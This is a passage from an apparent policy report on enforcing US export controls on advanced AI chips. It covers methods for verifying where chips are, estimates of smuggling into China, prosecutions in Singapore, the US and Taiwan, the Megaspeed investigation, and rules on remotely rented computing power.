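Nvidia is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It will reportedly come first to Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, as part of optional software for managing data centers. An honest operator could use it to show that its chips have not moved. A smuggler could choose not to install it, unless Congress makes location checks compulsory, as the proposed Chip Security Act would. BIS would also have to get the results from Nvidia, which would find it hard to refuse a legal demand for them because it is a US company.

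### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald compare these methods with several others that BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate how hard each method is to evade and how much access it needs to a company's premises and data. They do not rate whether a host government must agree, so the last column of the table is based on the general rule that officials need another state's consent to use their powers there. The effectiveness ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, which they have not tested in practice.

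| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness | Does the host state need to consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of sales and shipping documents | Low | Forged papers | Not for records held by US companies; usually yes to compel foreign ones |
| Site visits | High | Cost and staged equipment | Yes for US officials; a private auditor can rely on the owner's permission if local law allows |
| Inspections by video | Medium | Fake video | Probably, if US officials run them; not normally for a private auditor |
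| Random requests to return a chip | High | Swapped serial numbers | Not for a request under a contract or license; probably for a register that covers resales |
| Signal delay | High | Chips that do not reply | Not normally, but the state could block the signals |
| Customer checks before a sale | Medium | Shell companies with hidden owners | Not for public records or what the buyer supplies; yes to compel more |
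| Audits of an exporter's customer checks | Medium | Customers the exporter fails to report | Not for an exporter in the United States |

Exporters check customers before a sale, so these checks don't show where the chips are after export. The exporter collects the names of the buyer's owners, directors and parent companies, then compares them with US blacklists and company records. Software can do much of this, but it may miss a hidden owner if its data are old.

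For a video inspection, a company can install fixed cameras or have an employee carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. AI can now generate convincing live video, so the auditor should make unexpected requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that any tampering is recorded.

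Under a system of random return requests, BIS would pick a chip's serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This would take the place of an inspector's visit. Avellar and Grunewald argue that it would add little work for data centers, which already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

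That seems right for occasional requests, but not for a thorough check of one site. A data center with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year at that rate, fewer than the 59 random checks needed to detect a 5 percent loss. The deadline is also less strict than it looks, since someone could fly an H100 from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within a day. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established delivery company, whose records would make it harder to hide where the chip came from. A smuggler might bring back one card, but meeting repeated requests would soon become expensive.

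Private auditors could do many of the checks that BIS has too few officers to do. An American seller could make admitting an auditor a condition of the sale, without any agreement between governments. BIS would first have to set up a system for accrediting auditors. Auditors have no power to search a building or seize a server, and they may be reluctant to report a problem if they depend on the inspected company for future work. The host government could also forbid its companies to cooperate.

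The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make such cooperation a license condition. It can now do so for sales to the five countries added in November 2026, demanding inventory logs or regular location checks before the chips leave. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. BIS has fewer opportunities to impose such conditions on the US-headquartered buyers it exempted in those countries.

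Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks continuously, with video inspections occasionally and when something looks wrong. BIS could then save its few officers for the riskiest sales and the most suspicious results.

### Why new chips are easier to track than hidden ones

All these methods start from a known chip, buyer or site. A similar approach failed in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and did not detect a secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspectors who visit only registered data centers could likewise find every chip in place there and miss an unregistered cluster running elsewhere.

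Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat tracking new chips and finding hidden ones as separate problems. They are writing about an international agreement to limit AI development, but the distinction also matters for export controls.

New chips come from a handful of factories, where the maker can record each chip's serial number. Each company that later receives the chip can confirm delivery. If a chip disappears, officials know which one is missing and who had it last. This works as well for ten chips as for ten thousand, because officials track each chip individually. Chips could still be stolen in transit, and small thefts would be easier than large ones.

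Officials may not know how many hidden chips exist, who has them or even which country they are in. They have to search for buildings that could contain the chips, and smaller clusters could fit in more buildings. If states tracked every new chip successfully, they would need to search only for those sold before tracking began. Every year without tracking adds to the number they would have to find.

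It is easier to establish who owns AI chips than where they are. Epoch AI has traced most AI chips to named companies, but its catalog of large data centers gives locations for only about 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI has not tried to cover smaller sites.

Satellites can find some of the data centers that house exported chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection is reliable for data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that size. They base this on one test of a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They caution that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

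The limit is probably due to the cooling towers that reveal larger sites. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the area. Electricity companies can identify customers whose demand stays high day and night, but these customers also include cryptocurrency mines, factories and hospitals. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate modeling, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

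Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think a cluster of 100,000 would be hard to hide. A satellite image that clearly shows a large data center in China does not show whether the chips inside came from Nvidia or Huawei, or whether they were smuggled.

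## What did the smuggling cases in Southeast Asia and Taiwan show?

Singapore, the United States and Taiwan have each prosecuted people they accuse of diverting AI servers. Each government could act quickly against people and records on its own territory but could not easily find out what happened to the servers after they left. The governments also did not always share what they knew.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

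Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. It excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. The first, about 530,000 H100-equivalents, started from diversion cases that prosecutors or journalists have described, which total about 282,000. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

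The second estimate starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. It then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, for a total of about 700,000 chips.

In the first estimate, the Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, together nearly 90 percent of the reported total. Both figures rest on allegations, and Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The firmest evidence, a plea deal in a smaller US case over a company called Hao Global, covers only 1,776 H100s.

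Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered less time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. ChinaTalk extended that work to the end of 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips in 2025. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds that year, but their computing power tripled.

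None of these estimates covers 2026. Investigators have since broken up some large operations, but C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, still describes China's ability to get restricted chips as sustained and adaptive. It attributes this partly to poor coordination between jurisdictions.

### Singapore's fraud prosecutions

Singapore began its investigation after an anonymous tip, not a US request. On February 26, 2025, police raided 22 locations, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which shipped them to Malaysia, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Law minister K Shanmugam said he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, adding that Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

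Prosecutors could bring charges without knowing where the servers had ended up, because the alleged crime was lying to the suppliers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), officers of the Aperia Group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user. In a separate scheme, the man who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out. Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 H100s to the first case and 5,600 to the second.

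Prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026, and in July they brought money laundering charges and the first charges against companies. Police also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which they allege an Aperia officer bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds. Money laundering charges let the state pursue the profits even after the servers are gone.

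There is no sign of a verdict yet, 21 months after the first charges. Two of the three suppliers are American, so some of the evidence prosecutors need is probably in the United States.

### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case relies on US export control law. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor.

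Super Micro's co-founder and others allegedly arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, knowing that it would pass them on to China (Business Standard, *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*). The servers were often assembled in the United States. Super Micro then shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. Epoch AI thinks Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies.

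The $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that the company diverted most of them but explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025.

Those shipments came just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licenses for Southeast Asia. When the government announced the rule in January, Liaw allegedly urged an executive at Company-1 to hurry the orders through before it took effect on May 13, Business Standard reports. If so, the four months' notice gave the smugglers a deadline to beat. Chinese chipmakers had used a similar delay in 2023 to stockpile lithography machines.

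US officials needed little foreign help to bring this case. They could demand Super Micro's records under US law, and they arrested Liaw and Sun in the United States. But Company-1's records are abroad, and Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, is a fugitive.

ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай* reports that Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in the spring and that the judge scheduled a trial for November 2. The main charge, conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), carries up to 20 years in prison. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that Sun changed his plea to guilty in October and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw still denies the charges, and there is no sign of a verdict. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does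 not establish what part Liaw played or how many servers reached China.

Super Micro itself is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and it says it is cooperating with the investigation. In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme.

### Taiwan's indictments

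On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted a group that included one Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees for allegedly exporting AI servers to China illegally. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, which are newer than those in the US indictment.

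Prosecutors allege that 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. An attempt to send another 56 failed, and those servers are still in Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, the 74 contained about 590, a tiny number compared with the US case. But to trace all the servers, Taiwanese investigators would need evidence from Indonesia, Japan, Hong Kong and mainland China.

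The case also shows how an insider can defeat a company's own checks. Company staff were supposed to visit any buyer of more than eight high-end servers. But prosecutors describe the Nvidia manager, who authorized the release of the chips, as a key figure in the scheme. Other defendants allegedly set up fake websites and supplied false information.

Sending AI chips to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to use other laws, as Tom's Hardware explains. They are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager.

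Taiwan seems to have had less trouble than Singapore getting evidence from Super Micro. Investigators raided the company's Taipei offices, and Super Micro says its cooperation with Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of the two former employees. Nvidia has also promised to work with the authorities.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware by November 2025, including at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's staff counted servers with only about 86,000 chips at the sites they checked. Epoch AI bases its figure on the difference of about 50,000 chips, but this gap does not prove smuggling, because some chips may have been in storage or at other sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

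American and Singaporean officials investigated the company separately at first. The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and Singapore followed in February 2025. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarized in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

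On June 24, 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in Singapore with help from local officers. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of US interest in the company through this check. By then both governments had been investigating the company for four months.

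The same day, Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and took her passport. They suspected that companies had falsely declared where servers were going. This was harder to prove than a lie to a supplier because police had to establish whether the servers had left Malaysia, and the records that could show this were in other countries.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They returned her passport, and she left the country. They also gave her a stern warning and banned her from returning, because they believed she had understated her role in Megaspeed. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

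The US case is also unfinished. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check, but the joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang. According to the statement, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six other chip smuggling investigations under the current administration.

BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Megaspeed had been under public scrutiny since the press reported the US investigation in October 2025, and the controversy grew after reports about Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, according to The Straits Times. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls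 Tighten*.

BIS needs to find only a significant risk of diversion to list a company, so the listing does not establish guilt either. The listed companies include a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which had helped finance Megaspeed. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Alibaba denies the subsidiary diverted chips and says it will challenge the listing.

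### Three accounts of the same investigation

The three governments most involved in the Megaspeed case have given different accounts of who asked whom for help.

| Government | Evidence within its reach | Help it says it requested | Help it says it received or was asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Local company records and shipping declarations | Super Micro's cooperation, raised with US officials in July 2025 and repeatedly from September | "Limited information or assistance" from the United States |
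| Malaysia | Customs records and the data centers themselves | A US list of companies importing Nvidia chips, in December 2026 | No formal request from Singapore or the United States as of November 13, 2026 |
| United States | Nvidia's and Super Micro's records | An end-use check in Singapore, in June 2025 | Singaporean officers took part in the check |

Super Micro disputes Singapore's account, saying that it cooperated openly with the authorities there and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026). Both accounts could be partly right. Singapore is investigating several companies, so it may need Super Micro's records on the others even if those records contain nothing about Megaspeed.

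US officials have not explained why they gave Singapore so little help. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the Justice Department referred questions to its announcement of the Super Micro arrests, the State Department had nothing to add, and the FBI did not reply. One possible reason is that the Justice Department was preparing its own Super Micro case while Singapore was asking for help. US prosecutors often keep evidence confidential before an indictment, and the law restricts what they may share from a grand jury, the panel that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to indict. That would not explain why Singapore was still waiting in November 2026, eight months after the indictment became public.

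Malaysia's account is also hard to reconcile with Singapore's. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysian law enforcement for information about the servers in the fraud case. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November 2026 that Malaysia had received no formal request about Megaspeed, The Straits Times reported. Perhaps Singapore asked only about the fraud case, or contacted Malaysian police informally.

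Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani initially said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because he had neither credible evidence nor a formal foreign request. His ministry later stressed that it had not cleared the company and was checking whether anyone had re-exported its chips. By November 18 Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Johari wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. If any servers were shipped to China before Malaysia introduced its permit requirement in July 2025, exporting them may not have broken Malaysian export law.

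So each government was waiting for records that another could have obtained. Nvidia could tell US officials what Megaspeed had bought, Singapore had declarations of where the servers were going, and Malaysia could look for the servers. Comparing serial numbers from all three countries would have shown which servers were missing, though not necessarily who had taken them.

Since then, Singapore and the United States have agreed to keep discussing the case. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the two governments were trying to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips, The Straits Times reported. The governments have not published any rule on how quickly either must answer the other's requests.

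### Getting evidence and suspects from abroad

Police often share tips informally, but prosecutors usually need to make a formal request for mutual legal assistance to compel someone abroad to hand over evidence. If Singapore wanted Super Micro's emails, for example, its Attorney-General's Chambers could send a request to the US Justice Department. American officials would check that the request met the legal requirements, then ask a court to order the company to hand over the emails. This can take months, during which a reseller could close down or move its servers again.

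Many governments will use their compulsory powers to help another country only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own laws. This makes chip controls harder to enforce, because a sale that breaks US law may be legal where it takes place. Lying to a supplier to get its goods is a crime almost everywhere, so a request for help is more likely to succeed if it describes the fraud as well as the export violation.

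The same applies to extradition. The treaty between the United States and Singapore dates from 1931, when Singapore was a British colony. It covers a list of crimes that includes obtaining goods by false pretenses but not breaking export controls. The United States and Taiwan have had an agreement on legal assistance since 2002 but have no extradition treaty. If Chang is in Taiwan, US prosecutors may therefore have to rely on Taiwan to put him on trial there.

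An older case shows that cooperation is easier when both countries ban the same conduct. US prosecutors charged a Singaporean businessman with helping to ship oil to North Korea in breach of US sanctions. Singapore's police investigated him under their own United Nations Act, as CNA's *Singaporean wanted by FBI for allegedly violating US sanctions on North Korea* reports. Singapore has to carry out UN sanctions, so its police had a domestic law to apply, but no UN resolution bans the sale of AI chips to China.

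### How likely must punishment be to deter smugglers?

Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $10 million and resells them in China for $15 million, a profit of 50 percent. If the authorities catch him, he loses the profit and pays a fine. Let *p* be the chance of punishment, *m* the profit and *f* the fine, with both amounts as multiples of what he paid for the servers. On average, he loses money if:

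*p* × *f* > (1 − *p*) × *m*, or *p* > *m* / (*m* + *f*)

A fine of twice the shipment's value therefore deters him only if the chance of punishment exceeds 0.5 / 2.5, or 20 percent. With a fine of four times the value, the threshold falls to 0.5 / 4.5, or about 11 percent.

| Penalty on a $10 million shipment, besides losing the profit | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $95,000, about the maximum under Taiwan's trade law | 98% |
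| Fine of twice the value | 20% |
| Fine of twice the value, and seizure of the servers before resale | 14% |
| Fine of three times the value | 14% |
| Fine of four times the value | 11% |

ECRA allows civil fines of up to twice a transaction's value. Whether that is enough to deter smuggling depends on how often the authorities punish smugglers, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's rough guess that a quarter of diversion comes to light would put the chance of detection above 20 percent, but detection does not always lead to punishment. If the authorities fined half the smugglers they detected, the chance of punishment would be 12.5 percent. At that rate, a fine of four times the value would deter the smuggler in the example, but twice the value would not.

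The chance of punishment needed to deter smuggling also depends on the assumed profit. Epoch AI says resale prices in China may be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. At the upper end, a smuggler could make a 100 percent profit, and a fine of twice the servers' value would deter him only if the chance of punishment exceeded 33 percent. But brokers and shippers take a share of that profit. In the Singapore case, the S$38 million that one Aperia officer allegedly spent on his house is about 12 percent of the $250 million that Epoch AI estimates the group's servers were worth. If that was the group's whole profit, a chance of punishment of about 6 percent would be enough to deter it, though others in the group may also have made money.

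The formula also assumes that the smuggler can pay the fine. A shell company with $100,000 in the bank can lose only $100,000, however large the fine is.

Prison helps with this problem because it punishes the people behind the company. If the smuggler in the example would give up $20 million to avoid a prison term, adding that term to a fine of twice the value has the same effect as doubling the fine, and the threshold falls from 20 to 11 percent. But he has to believe that someone could arrest him. A long sentence in New York will not worry a broker who never leaves China, and even people who could be arrested may expect years to pass before they are sentenced. Sun's sentencing will come more than three years after the alleged scheme began.

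Losing access to chips can be a heavier penalty than a fine for a company with a real business. A fine of twice the chips' value would, by itself, make smuggling unprofitable once the chance of being caught reached 20 percent. If the smuggler also ran a cloud company that expected to earn $30 million from future Nvidia purchases, and would lose access to them if caught, a chance of about 9 percent would be enough.

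Megaspeed now faces that penalty. BIS will deny licenses for sales to the company by default, which could make it hard to replace broken equipment. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, points out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replies that nobody may lawfully export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed, wherever the chips were made. Under either reading, the listing wouldn't take away the chips the company already has.

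## Can controls reach chips that are rented over a network?

A company in China can use Nvidia chips it is not allowed to buy by renting time on them in another country. For example, its engineers can log in to a data center in Malaysia, upload their data and download the finished model. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for large arrangements of this kind. The US government can make chip sellers ask about a data center's customers, but usually the operator is the one who knows who is using the chips. Only the operator or the host government can directly cut off a user.

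### Why border checks miss rented chips

Suppose a Malaysian company imports 1,000 H100s for a data center in Johor and rents them all to a developer in Beijing. The customs declaration is accurate. An inspector checking serial numbers would find every chip in place, and a signal-delay test would correctly locate the chips near Singapore. The developer still gets the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it, without any smuggling.

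BIS used to treat renting out chips over a network as outside its rules. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the rental business to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ten importers of AI chips, though it suggests that some of those chips also went on to China.

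It is easier to cut off access to rented chips than to smuggled ones. An operator in Johor can close a customer's account in minutes and keep the chips, while a smuggled server in Shenzhen is practically beyond the reach of enforcement.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the May 2026 guidance

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited rentals indirectly, by capping how many chips could go to most countries. Buyers could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual license. Large cloud companies could have gotten a general authorization to build data centers abroad if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

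In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the rule and instead issued warnings about rented chips. It told exporters to treat a data center that trained AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible weapons or military intelligence uses. BIS could add a foreign company that did such training to the Entity List if the model could support those uses, Mondaq reports. A data center renting chips to a Chinese video company could still argue that it was acting legally.

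In May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still needed licenses to receive advanced chips, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Jakarta therefore could not import H100s without a license, but it could apparently still rent them from an Indonesian company.

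### The 12 million TPP threshold

Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data center outside the United States if it knows that the site gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

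The National Law Review calculates that exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which fit in 28 eight-chip servers.

A cluster just below the threshold is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on chips with the same peak speed as the H100. About 750 such chips could do the same work in five months. Developers of the most advanced models use far more chips, so the threshold affects them much more than it affects smaller companies.

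BIS also applies a second test, based on the October 2023 requirement. It now interprets exports "for an entity" to include exports to a data center where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. The table applies both tests to four hypothetical sites abroad, each with one Chinese customer.

| H100s at the site | H100s the Chinese customer uses | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 percent? |
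|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 600 | 400 | No | Yes |
| 600 | 200 | No | No |

According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that the 50 percent test has applied since 2023 and that companies that violated it should report themselves. The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban. Suppose a Malaysian company has rented most of its chips to a Chinese developer since 2024. To keep the customer, it must get a license by February 17, 2027, a date given in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). But its application would give BIS evidence of what BIS now considers an earlier violation by the chips' supplier. Some operators will probably end such contracts instead of applying.

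### Linked sites, middlemen and changes of use

BIS adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over physical or digital connections, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between them. If an operator runs 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta as a single pool, a Chinese customer with access to all of them is over the limit. Unconnected sites appear to count separately, so BIS would find it harder to apply the rule to a developer that rents from several unrelated companies.

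The rule also covers access through middlemen. If an Indonesian startup rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai, BIS would treat this as access for the Shanghai company. It would do the same if the startup supplied the company with a finished model. Read literally, the rule could cover a startup that trains a model for the general market and has one customer in China.

If a data center buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a license even though the chips don't move. According to WilmerHale, this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn their buyers about the requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)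 explains.

This part of the rule is probably the most open to legal challenge. ECRA covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority over computing services that foreign companies provide. BIS can answer that it is controlling the use of the hardware, but an operator could still argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers.

### The exception for recommender systems

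Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to choose which products or videos to show each user. They do not need a license under the data center control for computing power used only for such "commercial recommender systems", as long as BIS receives a report on the arrangement. The exception does not cover systems that generate new text, images, video or software.

A Chinese video app that rented 2,000 H100s only to rank clips would qualify, but not if it also used them at night to train a chatbot. The servers and the electricity bill could look much the same either way, so BIS has to rely on the company's report or on someone at the data center who can check what the chips are running.

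### Licenses for particular countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, however the buyer plans to use them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

US-headquartered buyers do not need this license. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the model, performance and quantity of the chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But the data center control does apply to American cloud companies, so one that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese developer needs a license, just as a Malaysian company would.

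Exporters have needed licenses for the United Arab Emirates since October 2023, and law firms describe the country's position differently. Holland & Knight refers to a new license requirement, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. Greenberg Traurig describes favorable treatment that the UAE already had under an earlier rule. Both agree that separate terms apply to the UAE.

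When BIS reviews license applications for the five countries, it considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian data center's chances of getting a license therefore depend partly on the Malaysian government. This gives the United States much better targeted leverage than tariffs, because the companies that suffer from weak enforcement are in the chip trade. BIS has also threatened to downgrade the export control status of countries that tolerate evasion.

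The rule also covers companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips and design their own instead. Chip factories and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is based in China, one of the five newly controlled countries or certain other countries. The factory or packager now generally needs a license unless the designer has approved or authorized status. Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight.

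### Who can see the customer

The table shows who normally has information about a data center's customers and what they can do with it.

| Who | What they can normally see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | The buyer, and what it reveals about its customers | Refuse to ship, or withdraw support |
| BIS | Export filings, license applications and exporters' records | Refuse licenses, impose fines or blacklist companies |
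| Colocation company, which owns the building but not the chips | The tenant's name and power use | End the lease |
| Cloud operator, which runs the chips | Accounts, payments, and how many chips each customer uses | Close an account immediately |
| Host government | Company, bank and data center records, if its law allows | Compel disclosure, prosecute or seize equipment |

Exporters must ask whether Chinese entities directly or indirectly own or control a data center's customers. If the operator refuses to answer and the exporter can't resolve the question, BIS treats the exporter as knowing of a prohibited use. This should stop many sales to secretive operators, but it is less effective against operators that lie or whose customers mislead them about ownership.

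Large customers are hard to overlook. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year. A customer spending that much normally signs a contract and pays from a bank account, so the operator has a name for the customer, though it may be that of a front company.

Colocation companies may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, cited in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Malaysian trade ministry did not have details of operators' Chinese customers either. Tan said that operators had never had to disclose these details and that most had signed confidentiality agreements.

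Malaysia plans to let officials compel data center operators by law to name their customers, though only for chips under US export controls. Its digital ministry expects to bring a data center bill to parliament in 2027, so the American deadline for existing rentals may pass before officials have that power.

### How Singapore, Malaysia and the industry responded

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule's details and "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Singapore neither endorsed the rule nor refused to cooperate. Singaporean cloud companies now need licenses for chips that American competitors in the same city can import without a license, which The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes as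 a two-tier environment.

Malaysia was more accommodating. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centers to comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He said the government would ask Washington to clarify the rules on licenses and services to third parties, then notify all 117 approved data center projects. Second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said "We will comply" and played down the effect, because Western companies run most of the largest cloud sites in Malaysia and mainly use the capacity themselves.

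In late November Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of the same Financial Times report, names the countries as Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and says it was unclear whether the hold was temporary. It also reports that some banks stopped providing a loan of about $500 million to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that planned to rent chips to TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

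Estimates of the wider cost measure different things:

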